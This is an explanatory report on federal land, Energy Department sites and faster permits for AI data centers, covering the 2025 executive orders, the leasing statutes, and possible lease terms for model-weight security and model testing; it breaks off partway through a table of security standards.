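# Federal Land, Energy Department Sites and Faster Permits for AI Data Centers, and the Obligations They Can Carry

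## What the government offers to data center developers

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Those that companies build for artificial intelligence (AI) need unusually large amounts of electricity. The largest class of data center draws more than 100 megawatts, enough to supply about 80,000 American households, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

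Since 2025 the US government has offered land to developers of AI data centers. Many of the sites belong to the Department of Energy, which inherited them from wartime and Cold War nuclear weapons programs, and some sites are still used for weapons work. A company that accepts the offer rents the land, pays for what it builds there and gets faster federal permits. In return, the government may also be able to ask for promises about how the company guards and tests the AI models on the site.

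### Why developers want federal land

Electricity is the main reason developers are interested in federal sites. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) cites an Energy Department projection of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. Building a data center usually takes less time than building a power plant to supply it, so developers look for places where power is already available or can be added soonest. Old nuclear sites often have heavy transmission lines, water and plenty of empty land.

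Getting enough power is hardest for the companies that train the most capable models, because training, the process that produces a model, needs a huge amount of power in one place. In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028 (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). Utilities typically take four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection to the grid, while the data center itself might take two years to build.

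The government can also offer permission to build. States and localities decide where most data centers go, and the Congressional Research Service found no single federal permit that applies to all of them. Local resistance has become a serious obstacle. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cited a count of about 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, that opponents or other problems blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. On federal land, a developer can avoid state and local land-use permits but instead faces a federal review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Anthropic thought this exchange was very good for builders because the executive branch can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up a county's.

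Anthropic stood to gain from the policy it was arguing for, and others are less sure how much time it would save. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, a note from the law firm Perkins Coie, warned that using federal land might be too slow and difficult for the industry's needs. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, judged that a federal site removes one bottleneck but leaves the harder ones, including leasing, environmental review, power and financing.

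A project in Paducah, Kentucky, supports the doubters. The Energy Department is turning over part of a closed uranium plant there to a data center campus. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists existing transmission capacity, water, fiber and land among the site's attractions. But the state utility commission had to approve the campus's power agreement, and the department expected construction to finish in 2031.

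### From the January 2025 order to four sites

The offer began under President Biden, who signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, and to lease them to companies through a competitive process, with conditions ranging from clean power to the security of AI models. The target was for developers to start building by January 1, 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

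*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) is a Biden administration order, and the official compilation of presidential documents prints it under Biden's name. Some web summaries call it a Trump order, probably because they confuse it with a different order on AI that President Trump signed nine days later, on January 23.

Trump's Energy Department took up the idea within months, announcing on April 3 in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) that it was seeking industry's views on 16 of its sites. The underlying *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cited Trump's order of January 23 as its policy basis, although Biden's order was still in force. But it kept much of Biden's calendar, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027.

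The department used the request for information to learn which sites attracted companies, what power they needed and what lease terms they preferred, not to solicit bids. It mentioned physical security and cybersecurity in one question, as possible challenges for a project, and asked nothing about testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The 16 sites were a mixed lot:

- Former uranium enrichment plants: Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio.
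- Sites of the nuclear weapons complex: Los Alamos, Sandia, Savannah River, Pantex and the Kansas City National Security Campus.
- Research laboratories: Idaho, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

The Energy Department sites varied widely in how large a data center they could hold. The department described Paducah as designed for up to 3 gigawatts and Portsmouth for 2.2. Sandia had found two plots of about nine acres each, and Los Alamos expected to have at most 100 megawatts for all its large-scale computing unless someone added new power. No site's stated capacity reached the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic expected one training run to need in 2028, so a developer planning a run that large would have had to supply most of the generation itself.

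On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He revoked the January order, told agencies to speed up permits for data centers, and told the Departments of Energy and the Interior to offer sites. The next day the Energy Department chose four places for its first solicitations, which are public calls for proposals from companies that want to lease a site. The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) explains the choice only in general terms, citing "enormous interest" in the April request and locations well suited to large data centers and new power plants.

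Idaho National Laboratory, the country's nuclear energy research laboratory, occupies an 890-square-mile site that has had 52 reactors, four of which still run. The Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee is home to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) describes new uses for Manhattan Project and Cold War land, including the reservation. The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium from the 1950s until it shut in 2013, and its cleanup is officially projected to last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons complex, processes tritium for warheads.

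Anthropic had recommended land in the western states, close to public land where developers could also build power plants. Of the four sites the department chose, only Idaho fits that description. By August 2026 the department had picked developers for Paducah and Savannah River and announced a project at Portsmouth, which was not among the four. It was not accepting the proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

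### What a developer gets, and which projects qualify

The Department of Energy expected to grant land through either a ground lease or an easement. Under a ground lease, the tenant rents bare land for a long term and builds and owns whatever stands on it. An easement is a narrower right to use land for a stated purpose, such as running a power line, without leasing it. A data center could stand on leased land and get its power from a line that crosses an easement.

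A developer that leases federal land gets a more demanding landlord than it would find in the private market. The Army leases that Doran and colleagues describe can run for up to 50 years, give the agency a right to inspect, and require the developer to restore the land at the end. Private ground leases usually provide for less inspection and less restoration. The right to inspect is a useful starting point for adding security or safety duties, because it already lets the government onto the site after the buildings are up.

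In its April request, the Department of Energy expected the developer to bear all costs and liabilities of building and running the data center, including grid upgrades that other companies have to make because of it. The developer would also have to comply with state and local electricity rules, even on federal land. The department describes an investment of more than $100 billion in the Paducah campus, all of it private. But in his July order, Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to set up financial support for large projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

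That support, and the quicker permits, go to what the order calls Qualifying Projects. The definitions are worth knowing exactly. A Data Center Project is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI training, inference (the running of trained models), simulation or the production of synthetic data. Such a project becomes a Qualifying Project if it meets any one of four tests:

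- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy has designated it as qualifying.

These tests are close to a formality for data centers, because anything large enough to count as a Data Center Project will ordinarily pass the second one. They matter more for "Covered Component" projects, the other class that can qualify, which include power lines, gas turbines, chip factories and other things data centers depend on.

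None of the four tests concerns protecting AI models or what those models can do. National security, which the tests don't define, is one way to qualify, and a project that qualifies another way need not show anything about it. Biden's order instead covered the "frontier AI data center", one capable of producing a model about as good as the best of its time. The July definition depends on electricity, so it covers centers that only answer customers' queries as well as those that train new models.

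Trump told the two departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" for the land, consistent with the law. He neither required nor forbade security or safety terms in the leases.

### Security obligations and safety obligations

Before the July order, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in *Special Compute Zones* that the government should ask tenants for more than rent. It reasoned that an AI company that spends enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers risks falling behind competitors that don't. IFP considered fast access to energy the most valuable thing the government can give AI companies, and proposed giving it in exchange for security commitments so that good security would stop being a handicap. It thought the security terms of Biden's order were too weak and asked Trump for a stronger order. The July order provided much of the faster access but required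 no security commitments in return.

IFP's case is mainly about theft. It extends to testing models only if testing also makes a company fall behind its competitors, which is plausible but needs its own argument. The January 2025 order includes both kinds of duty, protecting against theft and testing models.

A security obligation is a duty to protect the site, its hardware, data or model weights from theft, sabotage or foreign influence. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Biden told the departments to require compliance with technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and he expressly included model weights in the property to be protected.

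Biden's terms also included a safety obligation. The owners or operators of frontier data centers had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The memorandum was for joint research and evaluations to assess the national-security and other significant risks of the models on the site.

A company can fulfil one of these duties and fail at the other. It might guard its weights perfectly but sell access to a model that helps a customer make a weapon, or its model might pass every test and then be stolen. The duties also suit different parties. Whoever runs the building can control its doors, staff and networks, but only a company that controls the model can readily open it to evaluation. That company may be a customer of the lessee and have no contract with the government. Biden's order allowed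 for such arrangements, since it did not require a data center's owner to operate it.

A reader checking a lease or permit for either duty should first find the words that create it, which may be in the lease, a permit condition or a security plan that the lease makes binding. An announcement that a project serves national security does not create the duty. The reader should then check whether those words bind only the lessee or also the companies that rent its computers and train models on them, and what the government can do about a breach. If its only remedy is to end the lease on a $100 billion campus, the government may hesitate to act at all, and a memorandum of understanding may carry no penalty.

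## What the law lets an agency require of a tenant

A drafter has to check that the Department of Energy has the power to impose a security or safety term before writing it into a lease. That power comes from Congress, which controls federal property under the Constitution. A president can tell the department how to use its leasing powers but can't expand them.

Section 9(a) of President Trump's July 2025 order ties the offer of land to two Energy Department statutes, 42 U.S.C. 2201 and 42 U.S.C. 7256, and to the Interior Department's own land law. The order also requires both departments to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive land. Commerce could use that consultation to ask for testing by CAISI, although the order doesn't direct it to.

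The Department of Energy had described its powers differently in its April 2025 request for information, citing section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act (the paragraph of 42 U.S.C. 2201 that deals with property) and 40 U.S.C. 1304(b).

### What each statute allows

Section 161g is broad. Congress wrote it for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose property powers the Energy Department inherited. Under the text in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2201*, the commission may "sell, lease, grant, and dispose of" real property. The section sets no maximum lease term or rule on rent, and it doesn't mention conditions.

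That leaves room for bargaining, since a power to lease land normally includes a power to settle the terms. But a challenger could rely on two phrases in the statute. The commission has its powers for "the performance of its functions", so a lease term should connect to something the department does. It may also lease only "as provided in this chapter", which a challenger could read as requiring a further leasing provision elsewhere in the Act. Congress did write a separate provision for land at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State, and the U.S. Code requires fair market value there. The separate provision is some evidence that section 161g wasn't enough by itself, though Congress more likely wrote it to free Hanford from a law on advertising for bids, which the provision expressly sets aside.

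The Department of Energy treats section 161g as sufficient. Its *Real Property* describes a "unique authority" under the Act to dispose of or transfer property, and reports more than 30 transfers of sites, facilities or property rights in ten years.

42 U.S.C. 7256 gives the Secretary of Energy two leasing powers. Subsection (a) lets him sign leases he thinks necessary or appropriate to carry out the department's functions. The Department of Energy's *Real Property Desk Guide* (2011), a non-binding handbook for its property staff, limits leases under subsection (a) to five years including all options, which is far too short for a data center.

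Subsection (c), which the guide calls the Hall Amendment, suits AI terms better. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may set the terms he "considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest". Protecting model weights from foreign spies easily fits those words, and testing a model for weapons-related dangers plausibly does too. Congress used similar wording for leases on military bases, as OpenJurist's *10 USC 2667* shows. Because the statute leaves the terms to the Secretary's judgment, a court would probably defer to a reasoned choice. But OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 7256* lists only two court decisions that apply the section, the later one from 1999, so little case law supports this prediction.

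Subsection (c) covers only some land. The government must have acquired the property, the department must have no current need for it, and it must be at a facility "to be closed or reconfigured". The closed plant at Paducah clearly qualifies, and the larger of the two areas on offer at Oak Ridge, which includes the site of the demolished K-25 uranium plant, probably does too. The smaller area is just outside the fence of a working national laboratory, and Savannah River is still a working weapons site. At sites like these, the department would have to argue that it was reconfiguring the facility, and section 7256 doesn't define "reconfigured". Land that the government withdrew from the public domain, which is common in the West, doesn't count as acquired, so a drafter at Idaho would need to check the title of the particular parcel.

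The limit on length is easier to handle. A lease under subsection (c) can run for 10 years, with an option to renew for longer if the Secretary finds that the lease would promote national security or be in the public interest. The Department of Energy's guide caps the total at 40 years, a figure that isn't in the statute. In its solicitation for Oak Ridge, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the department expected a data center to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build, and then to operate for at least 10 years. A 10-year lease without renewal would leave the tenant 6.5 to 8.5 years of operation, minus any time it needed to clear the land. Lenders would be unlikely to accept that, so a realistic lease needs the renewal option. The Secretary's finding is a good place to record why the tenant's security duties matter, and the department could make renewal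 depend on the tenant having met them.

Subsection (c) also lets the Secretary charge less than market rent and accept payment in kind, including services that protect the leased property, so a tenant could pay part of its rent by providing guards and fences. Model weights belong to the tenant or its customer and aren't part of the leased property. To discount rent for guarding them, the Secretary would have to rely on the general permission to charge less. However, the Department of Energy warned Oak Ridge bidders that below-market land could restrict their access to its loans. If Congress lets the department keep the rent, the department can spend it only on administering the lease, maintaining the property or cleaning up the site. Administering the lease might include paying inspectors, but could hardly include paying for a model testing program.

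The department's citation of 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) looks like a mistake. That provision lets agencies transfer land to states and localities that want to widen a public road, and the department's own guide describes it the same way. The department may have meant 40 U.S.C. 1314, the general easement statute, under which any "person" can apply for an easement. In its later Oak Ridge solicitation, the department relied only on the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own easement power in section 161q.

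These are the terms of each provision:

| Provision | What the department may grant | Longest term | Price | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 161g, 42 U.S.C. 2201(g) | Leases of its property | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Section 161q, 42 U.S.C. 2201(q) | Rights-of-way for power lines, roads and other purposes | None stated | None stated | Whatever the department thinks advisable; forfeiture for breach |
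| 42 U.S.C. 7256(a) | Leases that serve its functions | None stated; five years under the 2011 guide | None stated; normally market rent under the guide | Whatever leases the Secretary thinks "necessary or appropriate" to those functions |
| 42 U.S.C. 7256(c) | Leases of acquired, unneeded property at a closing or reconfigured facility | 10 years, plus a longer renewal on a finding | May be below market or in kind | Whatever promotes "national security or the public interest" |
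| 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) | Transfers to states and localities for road widening | None stated | With or without payment | Whatever protects the government's interests |
| 40 U.S.C. 1314 | Easements, except over public land | None stated | With or without payment | Whatever protects the government's interests; termination for breach |

Security terms belong in the lease, even though the two easement powers come with explicit remedies for breach. At Oak Ridge, the department planned to grant easements to the utilities that would serve the site, and a utility has no control over AI models. Doran and colleagues note that where a project includes its own power plant, agencies may also be able to use property powers that Congress wrote for energy projects.

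A drafter should cite 7256(c) wherever the land qualifies, even if the department also relies on section 161g, because only 7256(c) expressly connects lease terms to national security.

### Landlord and regulator

A regulator makes rules for everyone in an industry, including companies that want nothing from the government. Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act grants powers of this kind as well as the power to lease. Section 161b lets the commission set standards for anyone who possesses certain nuclear materials, and a company can't avoid those standards by building on its own land. The section grants no comparable power over AI models.

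If the department can put a duty in a lease, it doesn't need to risk imposing the same duty under section 161i. That section lets the commission govern "any activity authorized pursuant to this chapter" to minimize danger to life or property, and a data center on land leased under the Act is arguably such an activity. But Congress wrote that power for nuclear work, and a court might well refuse to extend it that far.

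An agency leasing out land can set terms that no statute imposes on the whole industry, because they apply only to the company that wants the land, and that company can refuse. The Department of Energy already does this at Oak Ridge, where it accepts bids only from companies with majority domestic ownership and can require the tenant to remove its buildings when the lease ends. No general federal rule imposes either requirement on all American data centers. The department also reserved the right to impose requirements "necessary or desired" to keep a lease in line with the law and with its own policies. It can adopt a policy on model security without waiting for Congress, and could then use this right to apply the policy to tenants.

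One objection to setting policy through leases is that officials could obtain by contract what Congress has declined to enact. The objection would be strong if federal land were the only practical place to build, since a company could hardly refuse the terms. But developers still build mostly on private land, so for now a company that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. That alternative also limits what the department can get, because a tenant will accept a demanding term only if the site is worth it.

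### A lease is not a purchase

Federal agencies normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook on how to run competitions and write contracts, when they buy things. In the Oak Ridge solicitation, the Department of Energy stated that the regulation doesn't apply, because the department is granting the use of land and not buying anything.

This lets the department negotiate with one bidder or several, waive small defects in a proposal, or cancel the whole competition at its sole discretion. It also kept the right to grant the land in some other way. This freedom helps anyone who wants a new kind of security term, because the department can raise the term in negotiation even if it wasn't in the solicitation.

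Bidders lose protections in return. The department won't tell a company what was missing from an incomplete proposal, and it doesn't allow appeals of its review of a bidder's foreign connections. Bidders also agree to indemnify the government against claims related to the solicitation. The Government Accountability Office and the Court of Federal Claims hear protests about federal procurements, so a company that lost a bid for a lease would have to persuade one of them that the deal was a procurement. Otherwise it would probably have to try an ordinary federal court.

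The government also gives something up by using a lease instead of a procurement contract. Procurement contracts usually come with standard clauses, including one on basic protection of the contractor's information systems. Land leases have no equivalent set of cybersecurity terms, so a lease contains a security duty only if the agency writes one in.

A losing bidder could also argue that a lease is a purchase of services if the tenant pays its rent in computing time. This could come up at Oak Ridge, where one of the department's aims was to find opportunities to support the laboratory's own computing needs from October 2028. The argument would be weaker against a duty to guard model weights or submit models for testing, because the department would get no goods or services for its own use.

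### A model-testing duty against the limits

Suppose the department wants a lease to bar anyone from offering customers an AI model from the site until CAISI has tested whether it can help with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Little law addresses lease terms like this, so any forecast of how a court would rule rests mostly on general principles.

The term needs a connection to the land or to the department's mission. The department's guide allows outside use of its land only where the use is consistent with the mission, security and public safety. At Paducah, under 7256(c), the Secretary could find that testing promotes national security, and that finding would probably be enough. At a site that depends on section 161g, the nuclear part of the duty is the easiest to defend legally, because the Act expressly charges the commission with protecting Restricted Data, the legal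 name for secret information about nuclear weapons, and the department runs the weapons laboratories. Biological and cyber testing would rest on a broader claim about the department's national security work. A test of a model's political opinions would have no evident connection to the land or the mission.

The connection also weakens the further a duty extends beyond the site. A rule for models that companies train or run on the leased land concerns the tenant's use of federal property, but a rule for every model a company makes anywhere would look like regulating the industry through a lease.

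A term that relates closely to the agency's mission can still violate the Constitution. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if they had no right to the benefit. The Supreme Court applied this principle to a public college teacher in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it distinguished conditions that define a government program from conditions that use the program's money to control speech outside it.

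A legal challenge to the testing duty would most likely rely on freedom of speech. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, but how far that protection extends to an AI model is unsettled. A duty to give testers access and report the results is easier to defend than a power for CAISI to block a release, which would give the company a stronger complaint that it needed official permission to publish. A drafter who wants a power to block should restrict it to specific, severe dangers and to use of the leased site. Those limits would make the term easier to defend in court but also much easier to avoid, because the company could release the model from elsewhere.

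A weaker objection is that testing exposes a company's trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found no taking of property where a company had knowingly submitted secret data in exchange for the advantages of a pesticide registration. A tenant that signs a lease with a testing clause is in a similar position, particularly if the lease also requires the testers to keep the material confidential. Courts apply stricter standards to some conditions on permits for land the applicant owns, but those standards fit a lease poorly because the bidder doesn't yet own anything there.

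The department would also need to give reasons for the clause. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored an important issue or failed to explain itself. The department would start with little on record about testing, because it didn't ask the industry about it in its April 2025 request. Before including the clause, it should write down which dangers concern it, why this site calls for testing, how long a test may take, and why other tenants do or don't have the same duty. If it puts an identical clause in every lease, a challenger could argue that the clause is really a rule and needed public notice and comment. A tenant that has signed the lease would find it awkward to challenge a term it accepted, so a challenge is more likely to come from a bidder that lost or withdrew because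 of the clause.

Neither executive order settles whether the testing duty is lawful. Under section 10(c), Trump's July 2025 order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't use its language about easing regulation to strike out the testing clause. If the January 2025 order carried the same standard disclaimer, a safety group couldn't have used it to force the department to include such a clause.

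If the department had signed a lease with a testing duty before Trump revoked the January order, the revocation alone wouldn't have cancelled that clause, because the lease would have rested on a statute and the tenant's agreement. The department and the tenant could still have agreed to remove the clause.

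## The security and safety terms ordered for leases in January 2025

A department choosing lease terms can start from section 4 of President Biden's January 2025 order, which is the fullest official list. The law firm Foley & Lardner found the order much more detailed than executive orders usually are. No company seems to have signed a lease on these terms, so we can only guess how they would have worked. Drafters can still learn from the wording, including its weak points.

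The order gave officials wide discretion to omit lease terms. The Federal Register text required the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to include ten terms only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers and with defense, security or the public interest. A Secretary who believed that testing AI models would delay a data center the military needed could have dropped the testing term, and nobody outside the government could have sued to restore it because of the standard disclaimer in section 11(c). Still, each term applied by default, so a Secretary needed a reason to omit it.

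Biden set out what each of the ten terms had to accomplish and left the departments to write the lease clauses.

### What bidders had to submit

Section 4(e) required the two departments to open competitive solicitations by March 31, 2025. Each applicant would submit plans for building, financing and eventually removing the facilities. It would also submit one document describing the frontier training, or development of leading models, that it proposed to do at the site, and another describing its laboratory security, including which people and materials could enter.

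The government would have learned from these documents, before it chose a company, what kind of training would happen on its land and how well the company planned to guard the results. A department could then have attached the winner's security plan to the lease, making its promises binding. The order didn't require this, and a drafter who borrows the idea should add the requirement.

The Secretaries could skip any submission that they didn't agree would promote national defense, national security or the public interest. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a guide for developers by the law firm Gibson Dunn, therefore overstates the rule when it says they "must" require the submissions. Bidders would have had at most 30 days to apply, which is very little time to design security for a gigawatt-scale data center. Gibson Dunn advised companies to start gathering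 material before the solicitations came out.

Section 4(g) listed 16 unweighted criteria for choosing among bidders. One covered the applicant's safety and security measures, including cybersecurity, and its ability to carry them out. The others included financing, labor standards, energy efficiency, construction experience and the effect on competition, so a bidder with mediocre security could have won because of its strong financing. No criterion covered a company's record of letting outsiders test its models. One gave credit for plans to commercialize or otherwise deploy model weights developed at the site, and a bidder might have met it by publishing weights it was expected to guard under another criterion. A department would do better to set a minimum security standard for every bidder and compare those that meet it on the other criteria.

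### Guarding model weights and hardware

Section 4(h)(iv) contains the main security obligation, which is to follow technical standards that protect the site and its model weights. The standards are meant to prevent theft and sabotage by hackers, by disloyal staff or through equipment that someone tampered with before delivery.

The duty extends beyond the site. It covers whatever a company creates, buys, alters, uses or keeps there, and whatever it handles in the course of its work there. If a company trained a model on federal land and then copied the weights to its own data center in another state, the term, read naturally, would still require it to protect the copy. That makes sense, because a thief needs only one copy. But lessees would probably resist this more than anything else in the term, since the government's security rules would apply in buildings the government doesn't own.

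The weak point is the choice of standards. Biden left it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and its AI Safety Institute to identify which "available" standards applied, and he set no deadline. Their choice was supposed to reflect guidance written under two earlier orders, including his 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that 2023 order on his first day in office, six days after Biden signed the leasing order.

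Once a lease names a standard, compliance is fairly easy to check. An auditor can compare the company's controls with the standard, and penetration testers can attack the site to see whether the controls work. The order's security term didn't provide for audits or penetration tests, so a drafter should add a right to conduct both.

Biden also directed the Secretary of Defense, in Section 4(i), to issue binding regulations within a year to protect computing hardware on Defense Department sites that held frontier AI infrastructure. The rules had to include penalties and apply the high-impact standards of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. The Secretary had to review the rules at least annually. The Secretary of Energy was to impose substantively the same requirements at Energy Department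 sites, "to the extent authorized by law".

Regulations are easier to update than a lease clause because the department doesn't have to reopen the lease. They also let the department fine a tenant for a breach, which is milder than eviction. But a president can't create fines by executive order without authorization from Congress, and the qualifier about the Energy Department may reflect doubt that Congress had authorized them for private computers on that department's land. Inspectors could use inventories of chips and records of who handled them to check compliance. The regulations were due by January 14, 2026, almost six months after Trump revoked the order.

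Section 4(i) appears to contain a wrong cross-reference, which anyone copying it would need to correct. It ties the hardware rules to "subsection 4(g)(iv)", the selection criterion on bidders' security measures, but the intended reference is almost certainly the lease term in 4(h)(iv). The term on costs has a similar error, referring to a criterion about training plans where the clean power requirement was evidently meant.

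### Evaluating the models

Section 4(h)(v) contains the safety obligation, which required data center owners or operators to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on "collaborative research and evaluations." It protects against harm that a model could do even if nobody steals it, such as helping a customer attack a power grid.

It is easy to check that a company has signed, but much harder to judge whether it cooperates, because the term doesn't define cooperation. The term sets no date for testing, doesn't require testing before release and imposes no consequence if a model does badly. A company could have complied in full by signing and giving the testers a short look at a finished product. To avoid that, a lease should specify which versions of a model the testers get, when they get them, how long they have and who sees the results.

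The order also defined "non-Federal parties" as companies that contract with the Defense or Energy Department. A developer that only rented computers from the lessee would not have had to sign anything, unless the leasing department added a flow-down clause requiring the lessee to pass the duty on.

The testing term covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored" at the site. Read literally, that includes every small model a cloud customer downloads. A drafter would want a threshold and could reasonably adapt the order's own definition of frontier training.

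The same breadth is a strength when a company keeps its best model for its own staff. The testing and security terms don't depend on a sale or a public launch, so both would have covered such a model. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A lease that requires testing "before release" would not cover a model kept internal, but it would if it required testing at the end of training or before the company's own staff start to use the model.

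Section 4(h)(vii) would have required owners and operators to take "appropriate steps" to help use AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence. Those steps included regular joint assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites, but not of models that companies only ran there. Companies would also have had to commit to giving the government access to the models for national-security work, on terms no less favorable than market rates and, where feasible, in a form that didn't lock agencies into one supplier.

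The danger is that the government could be unprepared for a model's abilities, or unable to buy a model built on its own land. An agency could check compliance by looking at the schedule of assessments and the prices other customers pay. But the order qualifies almost every duty with "as appropriate" or a close variant. It also doesn't settle whether a developer could keep its usual limits on what customers do with a model. A lease should settle that, because a company that forbids certain military uses won't want to discover after building the data center that it gave up the right to forbid them.

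Officials said a company would own what it created on leased land (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*), so the access promise didn't make the models public property.

### Investors, spare computing and chips

Under section 4(h)(vi), lessees had to report who was financing both the data center and the models running in it, as far as officials needed the information to judge national security risks. They also had to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or Energy objected to on national security grounds. These terms guarded against a foreign government gaining influence or access through an investment.

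Officials could check the reports against corporate and loan records. The term sets no ownership threshold, lists no countries and doesn't say how often reports must be updated. This vagueness mostly favors the government, which could object to anyone, but lenders would dislike it. An ownership threshold, a list of countries and a deadline for the Secretary's objection would give lenders more certainty with little loss of security. The Energy Department kept a version of the idea at Oak Ridge, where bidders must be majority American-owned.

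The remaining two terms on AI are about competition and supply. Section 4(h)(viii) dealt with the worry that a few large companies would control the best computers. Owners and operators had to "develop plans" to offer small firms and startups whatever computing capacity they weren't devoting to frontier training. The order required only plans, although a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes it as a direction to make the spare capacity available. A company that used every chip for frontier training would not have had to offer any capacity. To give the term any force, a lease would have to reserve a share of capacity, which an auditor could then compare with usage records.

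Section 4(h)(x) was meant to reduce dependence on foreign chip factories. It applied only to AI developers that both own and operate a data center on a federal site, so it excluded developers that rent and landlords that develop no AI. A covered developer could either buy an "appropriate share", by value, of its most advanced processors from US factories or write a plan to qualify American-made chips for its data centers "as soon as practicable". Officials would have determined the share for each project, according to Insurance Journal's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Power for AI Data Centers* (2025). Purchase records would show where each chip came from, but the term gave no number for the required share, so the records alone could not establish whether a developer had bought enough.

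Lessees also had to bring enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and to look into sources such as geothermal. The definition of clean power included fossil fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Lessees had to pay for everything, including environmental reviews, transmission lines, removal of the buildings and fair market rent. In exchange for these duties, Biden offered land and faster permits, but not cheap land. The White House summary listed high labor standards and prevailing wages among the lease obligations, but the order itself only required bidders to describe them and the Secretaries to consider them.

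### Reception and revocation

Most of the public argument was about electricity and the climate. Tech industry groups welcomed the order, Parvini reported, while some liberal groups thought its environmental protections were too weak. The head of an association of state drinking water administrators complained that it didn't even require agencies to collect data on data centers' water use. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who had warned Biden against fast-tracking data centers, praised the order's attention to the grid and the climate but doubted that Trump would carry it out. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" and pointed out that Trump planned to revoke similar measures.

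The terms on AI got less attention. In the Atlantic Council commentary, Will LaRivee urged Trump to keep the order and defended the work with the AI Safety Institute as part of keeping America ahead in AI. He expected Trump might weaken the parts on safety and clean energy, and hoped the new energy secretary's interest in geothermal power would save the rest. IFP, the think tank that found the security terms too weak, also objected to the clean power rule because it thought gas turbines had to supply much of the electricity in the near term. Gibson Dunn thought data centers might be one area where the two administrations agreed. Trump did keep the offer of land, but he dropped the conditions.

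Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days. His administration said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), that the order would have burdened projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did include climate requirements, but none of its ten lease terms concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The fact sheet doesn't mention model weights or testing.

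When Trump revoked the order that contained both the AI terms and the climate terms, he signed a replacement the same day and could have copied the AI terms into it. He evidently didn't think they were worth requiring, so their sharing an order with the climate terms doesn't fully explain why they were dropped. That is different from finding them harmful or unlawful, and an official who proposes a similar term today would not contradict any stated policy.

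The Energy Department never issued a solicitation under the order. After missing the March 31 deadline, it published its April request for information instead. The request had drawn a couple of hundred responses by late May, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The department also missed the June 30 date for announcing winners. After the order was revoked, the law firm Pillsbury still described the department's solicitations as expected later in the year. The Defense Department appears not to have issued a solicitation either, so there were no winners to sign leases.

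### Standards a drafter can cite now

A security clause needs a standard that an auditor can apply. IFP recommended several that agencies already use:

| Standard | What it covers | Use in a lease |
|---|---|---|
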